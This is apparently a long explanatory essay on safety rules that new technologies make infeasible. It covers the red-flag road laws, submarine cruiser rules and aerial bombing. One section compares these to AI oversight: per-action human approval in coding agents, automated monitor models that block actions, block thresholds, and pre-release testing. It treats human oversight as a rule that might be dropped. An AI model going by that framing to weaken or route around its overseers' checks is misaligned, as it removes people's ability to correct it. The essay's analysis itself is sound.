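# When a technology's operating limits make an existing safety rule infeasible

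## What it means for a safety rule to become infeasible

In 1865 the British Parliament passed a Locomotives Act that required a person to walk in front of every self-propelled vehicle on public roads, carrying a red flag and warning people with horses that it was coming. Thirty years later the rule was holding back the motor car, and in 1896 Parliament exempted light vehicles from it. Other technologies have conflicted with safety rules in much the same way. Nobody can use the new machine to full effect while following the rule, so either the rule or the machine has to change. People dispute which one changes and whether it had to be that one. This dispute now matters in practice because companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar choice about how people supervise it.

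### The walker, the flag and what replaced them

Parliament wrote the 1865 Act with steam traction engines in mind. These were heavy machines that drove ploughs, hauled waggons and moved from farm to farm under their own power. They frightened horses, and people feared fatal accidents. The *Locomotive Act 1861* had allowed ten miles an hour on the open road and five in towns. The 1865 Act cut those limits to four and two. It required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least sixty yards ahead, warn riders and drivers, signal the engine to stop when necessary, and help horses past it.

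Parliament amended the rule in 1878 but kept the speed limits. In England, the walker could now be as close as twenty yards to the engine and only had to help horses past it when they needed it, and the rule no longer mentioned a flag. Some counties passed byelaws requiring the flag again, and by the 1890s even ministers had trouble stating the law correctly. Hansard records that Lord Harris, introducing a reform bill in the House of Lords in April 1896, said the walker went 40 yards in front with a flag. Two months later Henry Chaplin, the minister responsible, gave the Commons the right distance but said the walker carried a red flag.

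By then the courts had ruled that a "locomotive" was any vehicle not powered by a horse or its rider's legs. A motor tricycle therefore needed three attendants. Harris called it "obviously impossible for light locomotives to be manufactured and used" on those terms.

The Locomotives on Highways Act of August 1896 dealt with this by exempting a vehicle from the 1865 Act if it weighed under three tons unladen, gave off no visible smoke or vapour, and pulled at most one other vehicle. An exempt vehicle had to carry a bell or another equally audible device, show a lamp at night, and go no faster than fourteen miles an hour. In November the Local Government Board, Chaplin's ministry, lowered the limit to twelve, and to eight or five for heavier cars. The Board also required two independent brakes, a driver competent to control the vehicle, and a full stop whenever a constable or anyone in charge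 of a restive horse raised a hand. *The Motor Laws as They Exist*, a chapter of the handbook *Motors and Motor-Driving*, contains the text of the Act and the regulations.

Heavy engines got no such relief. Commercial Motor's *The Law of Locomotives*, a barrister's guide from 1916, still lists a speed limit of four miles an hour, or two in towns, and a requirement for an attendant to help with horses.

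### Norms, constraints, functions and substitutes

A safety norm is a rule or settled practice, legal or voluntary, meant to protect people from harm by an activity. Having a person walk in front of the engine was one such norm. The definition includes voluntary norms because many norms never become law, and people can abandon those without a legislature's approval.

An operating constraint is a physical or economic limit on how people can use a technology, such as its speed, size, accuracy, volume or cost. For example, a motor tricycle has room for a rider but not a crew, and hardly anyone would buy one to travel at walking pace. The 1865 rule conflicted with both constraints because it required a crew and a walking pace.

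The function of a norm is the protection it is meant to give, as distinct from the steps it prescribes. The sixty yards, the flag and the third crew member were steps. Their function was to ensure that nobody met an engine with an unprepared horse, and that somebody could get the engine to stop. *Alleged Breach of the Locomotives Act*, published in the Mexborough & Swinton Times in December 1883, describes a court case that illustrates the harm. A coachman near Conisbrough, with several ladies in his carriage and a nervous horse, waved at an approaching traction engine. The horse pranced as the engine driver kept going, and the driver said in his defence that he had taken the wave as an invitation to carry on.

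People can also follow a rule's steps without serving its purpose. Henry Hewetson, the English agent for Benz engines, reportedly sent his young son out with an inch of red ribbon tied to a pencil, because the law didn't specify the flag's size. A ribbon that small would not have made horses any safer. The story comes from Worcester People and Places' *Early Restrictions on Mechanical Vehicles* (2023), a local history page, and may be embellished.

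A substitute safeguard is a different measure meant to give the same protection as a norm that people no longer follow. The 1896 rules match the walker's old duties quite closely. The bell served to warn people, and the raised hand and the two brakes served to stop the vehicle. Only the walker's help with the horse had no replacement, unless one counts the driver's duty to stand still until the animal calmed down.

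Whether a substitute protects as well as the original is a separate question, which members of Parliament debated. Hansard records Henry Hobhouse warning the Commons in June 1896 against removing "proper safeguards" along with the restrictions, and Sir James Fergusson answering a proposed speed limit of ten miles an hour in July by pointing out that coaches used to go faster. Fergusson added that the new vehicles were easier to stop than a heavy coach with four horses and no brake. The old rule had kept light motor vehicles off the roads, so neither side had much of the evidence needed to write a better one. Harris had admitted in April that his department was drafting the bill "in the dark", since nobody in the country had experience of such vehicles.

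### Three grades of infeasibility

Harris exaggerated in using the word "impossible." A man could walk twenty yards ahead of a motor tricycle while two others attended it, but the owner would then have had no reason to buy it. People use "infeasible" for at least three situations, and what should happen next depends on which one applies.

In the first case, following the rule is impossible. The 1896 bill nearly created such a rule. As Harris introduced it, the bill required that light vehicles emit no visible vapour. A motorist with experience on the Continent told him that no engine could manage this in some weather. The Act as passed excuses vapour from "any temporary or accidental cause".

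In the second case, people can follow the rule, but doing so removes the technology's advantage. Under the four-mile limit, for example, a motor car was slower than a horse-drawn carriage and needed a larger crew.

In the third case, following the rule only takes more money or time. A farmer's contractor with a traction engine had to pay a third man and spend longer on the road between jobs, but the engine still ploughed as well as before. The same rule that burdened traction engines therefore came close to prohibiting cars.

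Strictly, a rule is infeasible only in the first two situations, when nobody can follow it or when following it means giving up most of what the technology is for. The third situation is included because it is so often mistaken for one of the others. Anyone who wants to get rid of a rule has a reason to say that following it is impossible when it is only expensive, and outsiders may not know enough about the technology to tell the difference.

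Competition makes it even harder to distinguish an infeasible rule from an expensive one. Chaplin complained to the Commons that France and America were already using the new vehicles and that foreigners held the chief patents. The same rule on the same vehicle is an annoyance if every manufacturer bears the expense, but British manufacturers can lose the industry if they alone bear it.

### Five things that can happen

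When a norm and a technology conflict, there are roughly five ways out, and British road law supplies a version of each.

1. People drop the rule. Parliament did this with the flag in 1878, for England, and put nothing in its place.
2. The authorities make an exception and leave the rule standing for everyone else, as they did for vehicles under three tons.
3. Somebody finds a substitute safeguard, such as the bell and the brakes.
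4. Engineers redesign the technology so that it complies, or so that it no longer does the harm. Builders of steam carriages in the 1830s had hidden the moving parts, burned coke to avoid smoke and muffled the exhaust, all to make their machines less offensive on the road. The makers of traction engines had forgotten these lessons by the 1860s.
5. Whoever controls the technology withholds it until it can meet the rule. Britain came near to this with the motor car before 1896, though by accident, since nobody in 1865 was legislating about motor cars.

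Real cases combine these outcomes. The 1896 Act both created an exception and introduced substitutes, and its condition about smoke also pushed designers towards a cleaner engine. The first three outcomes are hard to tell apart just by checking whether people still follow the old steps, so one also has to look at what has happened to the rule's function.

### AI agents and the practices for overseeing them

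The AI systems at issue are mostly what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. An AI agent is such a system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent that makes the same mistake may delete files before anyone can step in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also distinguishes agents by their ability to act "with direct effects" on their surroundings. Its principles for managing agents include human oversight and interruptibility, which means that someone can halt the agent partway through a task.

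Oversight here means the ways people check, correct or stop an AI system. The one most like the man with the flag is per-action approval, in which a person approves each action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, does this in its Manual mode. According to its documentation, *permission modes*, it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands on the computer or reach the network. Claude Code once normally started in this mode. Manual mode requires many approvals, and reviewers pay less attention as the requests pile up. This is usually called approval fatigue, the term used in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

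An automated monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that reads an AI system's actions or reasoning and flags or blocks some of them. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for, touch unfamiliar systems, or seem to come from hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic made this the starting mode for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), and later versions extended it to all plans. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records, still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise.

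OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for its own programming agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and must request approval to reach outside it. With auto-review switched on, the request goes to a separate reviewer agent instead of a person. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Approval and monitoring apply while an agent is at work, but pre-release testing happens before a model goes into use. The developer, or an outside body with early access, tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving its testers. Under a commitment to pause, the developer promises that if tests show a model is past some level of danger, it will stop training or releasing such models until adequate protections exist. The promise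 is effective only if the tests happen and the developer honours it when a release is due.

Much of this is voluntary, at least in the United States. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes voluntary safety commitments that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in September 2026. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

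The terms used for the road example also apply fairly well to agents. Per-action approval is a norm, and its function is to have someone with judgment stop a harmful action before it happens. The operating constraint is that an agent can propose actions faster and in greater numbers than a person can read them. The automated monitor is the candidate substitute.

It is less clear which grade of infeasibility applies. Anthropic's documentation describes each mode as a different trade-off "between convenience and oversight", which sounds like the third grade, where following the rule takes extra time. The August announcement also bases its argument on large tasks that an agent can work on for hours without interruption. If agents are meant for such work, that argument belongs to the second grade.

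Regulators face a problem like Lord Harris's, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Five views, and where they part

One view is that people drop a rule once a technology makes it unworkable. Navies did this in submarine warfare with the cruiser rules, which required an attacker to warn a merchant ship and make its crew safe before sinking it. A second view, based on the history of aerial bombing, is that people return to the rule when the technology improves enough for them to follow it. A third is that organisations decide whether a norm survives, and that constraints matter much less than they seem to. Poison gas is the strongest example of this. A fourth is that engineers can build the safeguard into the machine.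 High-speed trading supports this view. For example, pre-trade checks test each order automatically before it reaches the exchange. The last view is that people should hold back the technology until it can comply, and they have held back some technologies before.

Some of the disagreement is factual. One question is whether the constraint left no choice, or whether someone chose to abandon the rule and then blamed the technology. Another is whether the old rule returns when the constraint eases, or whether people have by then got used to working without it. A third is whether a check that runs at machine speed can do the work of the person it replaces, or whether it keeps the same steps but no longer serves their purpose.

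Some norms depend on reciprocity: people follow them because, and only as long as, their rivals do. For these norms, what a developer expects the others to do, and whether anyone can hold all of them to the rule, may matter much more than whether a single careful developer could keep following it.

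## Submarines and the view that unworkable rules are dropped

Submarine warfare is the best example for the view that people drop a rule once a technology makes it unworkable. At the start of the First World War, German submarines followed the same rules as other warships when they met merchant ships. Germany had given up those rules by February 1917, and all sides did the same in the Second World War.

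In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) built a theory partly on this history. They compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient prohibitions on poison to recent treaties on landmines, and sorted the causes of success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much a state wants to restrain its enemies' use of a weapon, weighed against how much it wants to use the weapon itself. The more horrible the weapon, the more a state wants to restrain its enemies' use of it. Feasibility depends on whether states agree clearly on where the limit lies, can comply with it, and can tell whether others comply, and on how many states have to take part.

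The ability to comply is the condition that matters most for submarines. Even if a government sincerely wants a limit, signs it and orders its forces to observe it, the limit will fail if a captain cannot do his job within it. Scharre and Lamberth think this happened with both submarines and bombers, as states held back at first but stopped when they found out how hard it was in practice. They argue that militaries at war show restraint because they fear retaliation. A side that has already suffered the forbidden attack no longer has that reason to hold back, so the failure spreads.

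Lin (2017) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that in submarine warfare "humanitarian motivations were ignored when observing those restrictions compromised combat effectiveness". He could imagine the laws of war being ignored in the same way once AI-enabled weapons are everywhere. Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, a US Army War College paper on autonomous weapons, uses the same history to warn that states under pressure will abandon vague rules. He argues that governments should therefore settle precise rules on human control before the pressure comes.

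### What the rules asked of a submarine

The cruiser rules came from prize law, under which a navy at war could seize enemy merchant ships and certain neutral cargoes. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without notice, but merchant sailors counted as noncombatants, and the rules were meant to let a navy cut off the enemy's supplies without killing the people who carried them. Nobody drafted the rules with submarines in mind. Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the Hague conference of 1899, but the other delegates voted it down. At the time, many people expected such short-ranged boats to do little more than guard coasts. The agreements on naval war of 1907 and 1909 then set out rules for warships in general and did not mention submarines.

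The submarine of 1914 was a surface torpedo boat that could stay underwater for about a day. According to Mallison's *Studies in the Law of Naval Warfare*, a German ocean-going boat could run submerged for 24 to 32 hours at about five knots. On the surface, most such boats made ten to fourteen knots, compared with 28 to 30 for a destroyer, and some merchant ships could also outrun them.

Under the rules, a warship first ordered a merchant ship to stop, with a warning shot if necessary. Few merchant captains would resist a cruiser. A submarine had to surface to give this order because it could not fire its gun underwater, and surfacing gave up the concealment it depended on. The merchant captain could then flee, fire if he had a gun, or ram the submarine, which could sink it.

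If the ship did stop, officers boarded it to read its papers and search the cargo for contraband, meaning goods that a belligerent was entitled to keep from its enemy. A submarine doing this had to stay on the surface near a larger ship, with part of its small crew away, in waters where a destroyer twice as fast might appear.

A warship that found grounds to seize a merchant ship normally captured it. A prize crew then sailed the captured ship to port, and a prize court decided whether the capture was lawful. A submarine could hardly spare the men for a prize crew, and a German one would have had to send its prizes home through the British blockade.

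A warship could sink a captured ship only as an exception, and first had to put the passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety. A cruiser could take them aboard, but a submarine had no room. Its commander could leave people in their lifeboats, but in the open Atlantic they would not be safe in any ordinary sense. The treaty text of the 1930s did not count lifeboats as a place of safety unless the weather was fit and land or another ship was near.

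A merchant ship lost this protection if it persistently refused to stop or actively resisted the search. The warship could then use force, and even sink it. This exception became important once Britain told its merchant captains to resist.

The rules were infeasible for submarines in two ways. Taking a liner's passengers aboard was impossible, whatever the enemy did. A submarine could stop and search a ship, but doing so gave up surprise, and how much that mattered depended on how the merchant ship and the nearest warship could respond. A submarine that surfaced to stop a slow, unarmed steamer with nobody to call for help lost mostly time.

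### From warning shots to sinking on sight

In the first months of the war, German submarines mainly hunted warships, as the German navy had planned. Scharre and Lamberth write that the few times submarines attacked merchant ships, they fired a warning shot, searched for contraband and saw the crew to safety before sinking the ship. So commanders could follow the rules at least occasionally before the British adapted.

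In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. Germany retaliated in February 1915 by declaring a "war zone" around the British Isles, where its submarines could sink merchant ships without warning. The United States, still neutral, proposed that neither side use submarines against merchant ships except to enforce visit and search. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, answering that Germany had already claimed a right to "torpedo on sight" and that submarines could not follow the rules effectively anyway.

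On 7 May 1915 the German submarine U-20 torpedoed the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. In its protest, the American government stressed the "practical impossibility of employing submarines in the destruction of commerce" without disregarding humanity and fairness. It said that a submarine's officers could not examine a ship's papers and cargo or seize her as a prize, and that sinking her left everyone on board "to the mercy of the sea in her small boats".

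Germany argued from much the same facts. As Bell summarises its arguments, Germany defended its campaign as a reprisal for the blockade, as a necessity against a stronger navy and, by implication, as something the law had to accommodate because of the submarine's unique capabilities. The Americans concluded that Germany must not use submarines against merchant ships, and the Germans concluded that the old rules could not govern submarines. The facts support either conclusion, because they show only that the rule was incompatible with this use of submarines, not which of the two should give way.

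The Americans prevailed for a while. In August 1915, after another sinking and another protest, Germany ordered its commanders not to sink passenger ships without warning and to provide for the safety of the people on board. Attacks on merchant ships fell for the rest of the year, and periods of attack and restraint alternated through 1916. Germany seems to have complied with the rule in large part by attacking less.

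In January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain. The United States broke off relations within days and declared war in April. German submarines were no worse at stopping and searching ships in 1917 than they had been during the earlier lull in unrestricted attacks. Britain had grown better at fighting back, but the larger change was that Germany had become more desperate to break the stalemate and more willing to risk angering the United States.

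### The same rule, written down three more times

After the First World War, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, France and other countries replied that the problem was how navies used them. The delegates restated the old rules in a treaty that applied them explicitly to submarines, but it never took effect.

Governments tried again in London in 1930. The United States now supported abolition, arguing that submarines "revolted the conscience of the world", according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). The conference left submarines legal and restated the rule. Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty forbade any warship, "whether surface vessel or submarine", to sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted.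 A protocol of November 1936 preserved the article when the rest of the treaty lapsed, and Germany acceded to the protocol.

Restating the rule did not make submarines roomier or tougher. In the Second World War they reached 17 to 20 knots on the surface, still much slower than a destroyer, and were only a little faster underwater than before. Scharre and Lamberth call the restatements "effectively pointless", and they restrained captains at sea for only weeks.

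On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered all German ships, including submarines, to obey the law on warning merchant ships before attacking. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and even unarmed ships could now report a submarine's position to the navy by radio. Germany soon permitted attacks without warning on ships "recognized beyond doubt as hostile", on ships sailing without lights near the British Isles, and on ships that used their radios when stopped. Passenger ships stayed off limits for the time being. Germany gave up the rule one category at a time, with a reason for each, and as the war went on every side came to sink merchant ships on sight.

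The United States went straight to unrestricted submarine warfare, without intermediate stages. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered its fleet to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". American submarines sank about 60 per cent of the nine million tons of merchant shipping that Japan lost in the war. Mallison notes that Chester Nimitz, their commander-in-chief in the Pacific, had written an article in 1912 recommending submarines for use against warships.

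### How far the submarine was to blame

Britain did much to make the rules unworkable. It began arming merchant ships in 1913, before the war. Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament that the guns were for defence against armed enemy merchantmen, and that the ships carrying them were "not allowed to fight any ship of war". The British ambassador assured Washington that the ships would never fire first. But Britain instructed their captains to open fire if a submarine was obviously pursuing them with hostile intent, even if it had not yet done anything hostile. It also told them that "any submarine approaching a merchant vessel may be treated as hostile" and instructed them to ram surfaced submarines.

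The British also used decoys called Q-ships, which looked like harmless merchant ships but carried heavy guns and naval crews. They lured submarines to the surface and then attacked. Mallison writes that a submarine attempting the "time-honored procedures of visit and search" became "a nearly helpless object of attack". In November 1917 Britain had 77 decoy ships in service.

With these measures the British made the prescribed steps dangerous. A warning gave the merchant captain time to aim or to turn, and a submarine commander who came close enough to search a ship might find that it was a warship. The American government acknowledged the problem in January 1916, when it told the belligerents that guns on merchant ships could only be meant to make them stronger than submarines and "to prevent warning and visit and search by them". It asked for restraint in both the arming and the attacks,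 but got neither. The policy made sense to the British because submarines were easier to sink if they obeyed the rules and angered the Americans if they didn't.

Still, the British could do this only because submarines were so fragile, a real operating constraint that they exploited. For a merchant ship, ramming or firing on a surface warship would have been suicidal, as Scharre and Lamberth point out. The safety of the merchant crew was a separate problem, because British policy did not make submarines small. Even if every merchant ship had been disarmed, a submarine commander who stopped a large vessel far from land would have had nowhere to put the people on board.

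The best measure of what a submarine could achieve within the rules would be the tonnage that German submarines sank after due warning before February 1917, divided between the gun, which they had to surface to use, and the torpedo. Mallison gives a total of more than 11 million tons for the whole war, and the Lieber Institute gives more than 12 million, in over 5,000 ships, but neither figure separates ships sunk after a warning from ships torpedoed on sight. Even so, the restricted campaign was not negligible. In 1915 and 1916 some German commanders, above all in the Mediterranean, sank a great many ships by surfacing, sending the crew to their boats and using the deck gun or explosive charges. It is debatable whether a lifeboat counted as a place of safety, but the crew at least had the chance to get into one. The use of Q-ships is further evidence that submarines surfaced to attack, since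 nobody would have fitted out a decoy against a weapon that always struck unseen.

The German decision of 1917 therefore falls between the second and third grades of infeasibility: a rule that takes away a weapon's advantage and one that only makes the weapon more burdensome to use. Obeying the rules meant fewer sinkings and more lost submarines, and Germany wanted more sinkings than it could get that way.

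The submarine's limits explain the Pacific war less well. German commanders gave up the rules in both world wars after trying them, but the US Navy gave them up against Japan before trying them. Mallison writes that Japan never gave a major role to protecting its merchant ships or hunting submarines, so an American submarine on the surface probably ran less risk than a German one in the Atlantic. American planners couldn't have known in December 1941 how weak Japan's defence would be, and their submarines had no more room for a freighter's crew than anyone else's. Even so, military value explains better than an inability to comply why the rules were dropped fastest in the war where stopping a ship may have been least dangerous.

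This is consistent with Scharre and Lamberth's theory, because they rank a weapon's military value above every other factor in whether states want a limit. By 1917 the submarine's military value was very high. Admiral Jellicoe, who led the Royal Navy that year, counted 277 destroyers, 849 trawlers and 867 drifters among the forces Britain was using against about 178 German submarines.

Scharre and Lamberth also give a reason for the cruiser rules' failure that is unrelated to hulls or crew space. The rules allowed submarines to attack merchant ships in some circumstances but not others, and limits of that sort have tended to fail in wartime. "No gas", by contrast, gave enemies what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a line so plain that both sides can settle on it without talking. Navies could have agreed to use submarines only against warships, and Scharre and Lamberth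 think even a complete ban might have held.

These causes all pushed in the same direction, so the history cannot show how much the inability to comply contributed by itself. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro instead emphasises how each navy was organised to fight. The history of poison gas is a better test of that explanation.

### Dönitz before the Nuremberg tribunal

Karl Dönitz commanded the German submarine fleet, then the whole navy, and finally succeeded Hitler as head of state. At Nuremberg, the Allies charged him with, among other things, waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 protocol.

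Much of the case against Dönitz concerned two orders. Standing Order 154, from early 1940, told commanders not to pick up survivors and to care only for their own boat. Harbin, in *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, treats it as the basis of the conviction. Just Security's *Sinking Iran’s Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* emphasizes the later Laconia Order. Allied forces had attacked a German submarine while it was trying to rescue survivors of the liner Laconia. In response, Dönitz ordered crews to stop all such attempts, including righting capsized boats and handing out food and water.

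Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, wanted written questions put to Nimitz, and the American judge, Francis Biddle, insisted on it. Nimitz answered that American submarines did not, as a general principle, rescue enemy survivors if doing so meant "undue additional hazard" to the boat or kept it from its further mission.

The tribunal still found Dönitz guilty of breaking the protocol. It declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it held him responsible for the sinking of neutral ships in declared zones and for the orders against rescue. The judges rejected the argument that a submarine could not carry out rescues, replying that a commander who could not rescue a ship's crew was not allowed to sink the ship and had to let it pass. The United States had taken the same position in 1915. The judges did not count the breaches of submarine law when they set his sentence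 of ten years, because of what the British and American navies had done.

Harbin, a US Navy lawyer, concludes that breaking the protocol had become "an unpunishable offense", and that keeping impractical rules may do more harm than good. He gives too little weight to Dönitz's conviction. The judges applied the protocol as law after all sides had ignored it for years, and did not accept impossibility as an excuse. But he has a point about enforcement, because the Allies could hardly punish Dönitz for breaking it without raising questions about their own admirals.

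### What is left of the rule, and the sinking of the IRIS Dena

The cruiser rules survive on paper. The 1936 protocol remains in force for 51 states, including the United States, though China signed neither it nor the 1930 treaty. Governments have made no new treaty on submarine warfare since. The US Navy's handbook for commanders repeats the rule and then lists exceptions, such as when a merchant ship sails in convoy with enemy warships or assists enemy military intelligence. The broadest exception, which fits both world wars fairly well, applies when the enemy has integrated its merchant shipping into its war effort and compliance would put the submarine in imminent danger or "otherwise preclude mission accomplishment".

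Lawyers have never settled whether practice in the Second World War changed the law. Klein, Purcell and McNally (2026) argue in *Submarines Cannot Escape the Reach of International Law* that submarines remain subject to international law. In September 2026 Egypt, Indonesia and the International Committee of the Red Cross issued *Naval warfare* (2026), an outcome document of the Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law. The document, which creates no new obligations, restates that nobody may attack a merchant ship except while it is a military objective, and that force used in visit and search must be the minimum needed to make the ship comply.

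Nuclear power has removed some of the constraints of 1914 and introduced others. A nuclear submarine can stay submerged for months and may outrun the ships hunting it, but it has no deck gun, so it cannot fire a warning shot. According to the Lieber Institute's article, coming up to periscope depth near a modern anti-submarine ship is so dangerous that a commander may have to attack by sound alone, without seeing whether the target is a warship or a freighter.

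The duty to rescue people after an attack has held up better. Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. Unlike the cruiser rules, which protect merchant crews before their ship is sunk, Article 18 applies after the sinking and also covers the crews of warships.

On 4 March 2026 the American submarine USS Charlotte torpedoed an Iranian frigate, the IRIS Dena, about 20 nautical miles off southern Sri Lanka. The frigate reportedly sank within two to three minutes. Sri Lankan rescuers saved 32 people and recovered more than 80 bodies. The crew numbered about 130, or 180 according to Responsible Statecraft. The Charlotte did not pick anyone up. Iran's foreign minister called the attack "an atrocity at sea".

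Because the Dena was a warship, the Charlotte did not have to warn it, and the serious legal dispute was about the duty to rescue survivors. An article in the Sunday Guardian described that duty as widely recognised to be impractical for submarines, which comes close to saying that navies have dropped it. Spectator Australia instead emphasised that the duty is clear unless a rescue would put the attacker's own forces at undue risk. The Just Security analysis, the most detailed of the three, also treats the duty as binding on submarines, as far as is feasible.

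It draws on the US Navy's handbook for those limits. A submarine must search for survivors unless this would mean "undue additional hazard" or keep it from its mission. In that case it should pass their location to a ship, an aircraft or a shore station at the first opportunity. The exception is nearly word for word what Nimitz told the tribunal in 1946, so what he described as his navy's practice is now part of its statement of the rule. Passing on the location is a substitute safeguard, since others do the rescuing while the submarine stays hidden.

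Most public reports do not indicate that the Charlotte passed on any location. Just Security still found no breach, reasoning that a message from the submarine would have made no practical difference because the Dena had sent its own distress call, rescuers arrived within the hour, and the Americans almost certainly knew that help was coming. That reading is reasonable, but it leaves the substitute largely untested. A proper test would be a ship sinking far from any coast without sending a distress call.

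A submarine's legal duties also depend on its radio. In its 2017 commentary on Article 18, the Red Cross committee accepts that a submarine need not report survivors if the signal would let the enemy detect the submarine. A footnote adds that the range of possible measures would change if submarines became able to transmit without revealing their precise location.

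## Aerial bombing and the view that rules return when technology improves

In its footnote about radio, the Red Cross committee assumes that a duty people cannot perform today may bind them once their equipment improves. Aerial bombing is the best evidence for this more hopeful view. In the Second World War, British and American bombers burned whole cities. By the 1990s, American crews were aiming at single buildings, and military lawyers reviewed the targets beforehand.

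Stephen Wrage, a political scientist at the US Naval Academy, asked in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* (2004) why air forces had followed the rule against bombing civilians so much better since 1990 than in the 1940s. He thinks norms start from moral principles a society already holds. When new capabilities make it easier for an air force to follow a principle, people come to expect it to do so. States then comply if doing so also serves their interests, though the benefit may be distant.

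Wrage argues that all of this favoured the rule in the 1990s. Laser and satellite guidance let crews aim at a legitimate target and away from the people near it. Because more bombs landed on their targets, crews could also use smaller bombs and fly fewer raids. The public had watched gun-camera footage from the 1991 Gulf War and expected near perfection, and NATO allies gave their commander lists of places not to hit. Accuracy is therefore only part of Wrage's explanation, but it is what distinguishes bombing from submarine warfare, where the constraint never eased enough for anyone to try the old rule again.

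### The rules before 1939

Governments began to regulate bombing before there were aeroplanes. In 1899 at The Hague they banned launching projectiles and explosives from balloons for five years, and they renewed the ban in 1907, according to *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare*. The Hague Conventions of 1907 also prohibited bombarding undefended places, but the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law* points out that nothing prohibited indiscriminate bombardment of civilians in a defended place. Few large cities in a modern war would count as undefended.

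The Commission of Jurists tried to close the gap with a draft code for air warfare, the second part of its *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923). Article 22 forbade bombing meant to terrorise civilians, injure noncombatants or destroy non-military private property. Article 24 permitted attacks only on listed military objectives: forces, military works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use. If a crew could not hit one of these without bombing the population indiscriminately, the aircraft "must abstain from bombing".

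So the jurists had foreseen that the rule might be infeasible, and had decided that the attack should not go ahead if it was. The judges at Nuremberg later took the same position on submarines. No government ratified the draft, though the U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) called it the best thinking on the subject to date.

On 30 September 1938 the Assembly of the League of Nations adopted a resolution that Britain had proposed. Forty-nine states were represented. A minister, R. A. Butler, read its three principles to the Commons the following March, as Hansard (1939) records:

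1. The intentional bombing of civilian populations is illegal.
2. Targets must be legitimate military objectives, and the attacker must be able to identify them.
3. An attack on such a target must not bomb civilians nearby through negligence.

The League added no penalty. It recommended that its Council circulate reports on air raids in Spain and consider sending investigators elsewhere, and China soon requested investigators because of Japanese raids on its cities. *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938), published in The Spectator while the Assembly was still debating, said the proposals had "little more than a melancholy academic interest". It argued that such an agreement is valuable only if it is practicable and there is general confidence that everyone will observe it. The first condition concerns the operating constraint, and the second is reciprocity. Both failed within two years, and historians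 still disagree about which failure did more damage.

### From daylight to darkness

On the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked all sides to refrain from unrestricted bombing. Britain agreed at once, and Germany agreed on 18 September. Bomber Command of the Royal Air Force (RAF) limited itself to attacking the German fleet and dropping leaflets. Wrage notes that it even spared warships in dry dock for fear of killing civilians.

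Britain also had practical reasons to follow the rule. Germany had the stronger air force, and Britain wanted time to build bombers and train crews. British planners also doubted that they could hit a military target on land without hitting anything else. Wrage thinks this doubt helped preserve the rule for a while, because a leader who did not want to be the first to kill civilians could not trust his own crews to avoid hitting them.

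In a real air war, the RAF planned to attack selected points in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in daylight. The bombers would fly in close formation and hold off fighters with their own guns. Three operations against German warships in December 1939 tested this tactic. On the 3rd, all 24 Wellington bombers returned. On the 14th, the RAF lost six of twelve. On the 18th, 22 aircraft met German fighters, which had learned to attack from the side, where the Wellington had no guns, and only ten returned.

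Sir Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, the head of Bomber Command, then estimated that he might lose half the force in the Ruhr attack. Meanwhile the crews dropping leaflets over Germany at night were coming home almost unharmed. By the spring of 1940 Bomber Command was becoming a night force. On 19 March it made its first raid on a land target, a seaplane base on the island of Sylt, chosen because no civilians lived nearby. Forty-one crews said they had found and bombed it, but photographs taken afterwards showed no damage.

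On 15 May, a day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the War Cabinet allowed attacks on industrial targets east of the Rhine. For the next year the Air Ministry sent crews out at night to bomb oil plants, railway yards and aircraft factories. In October Sir Richard Peirse, the new head of Bomber Command, privately estimated that one in three aircraft found their target on short flights and one in five on long ones.

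### The Butt Report

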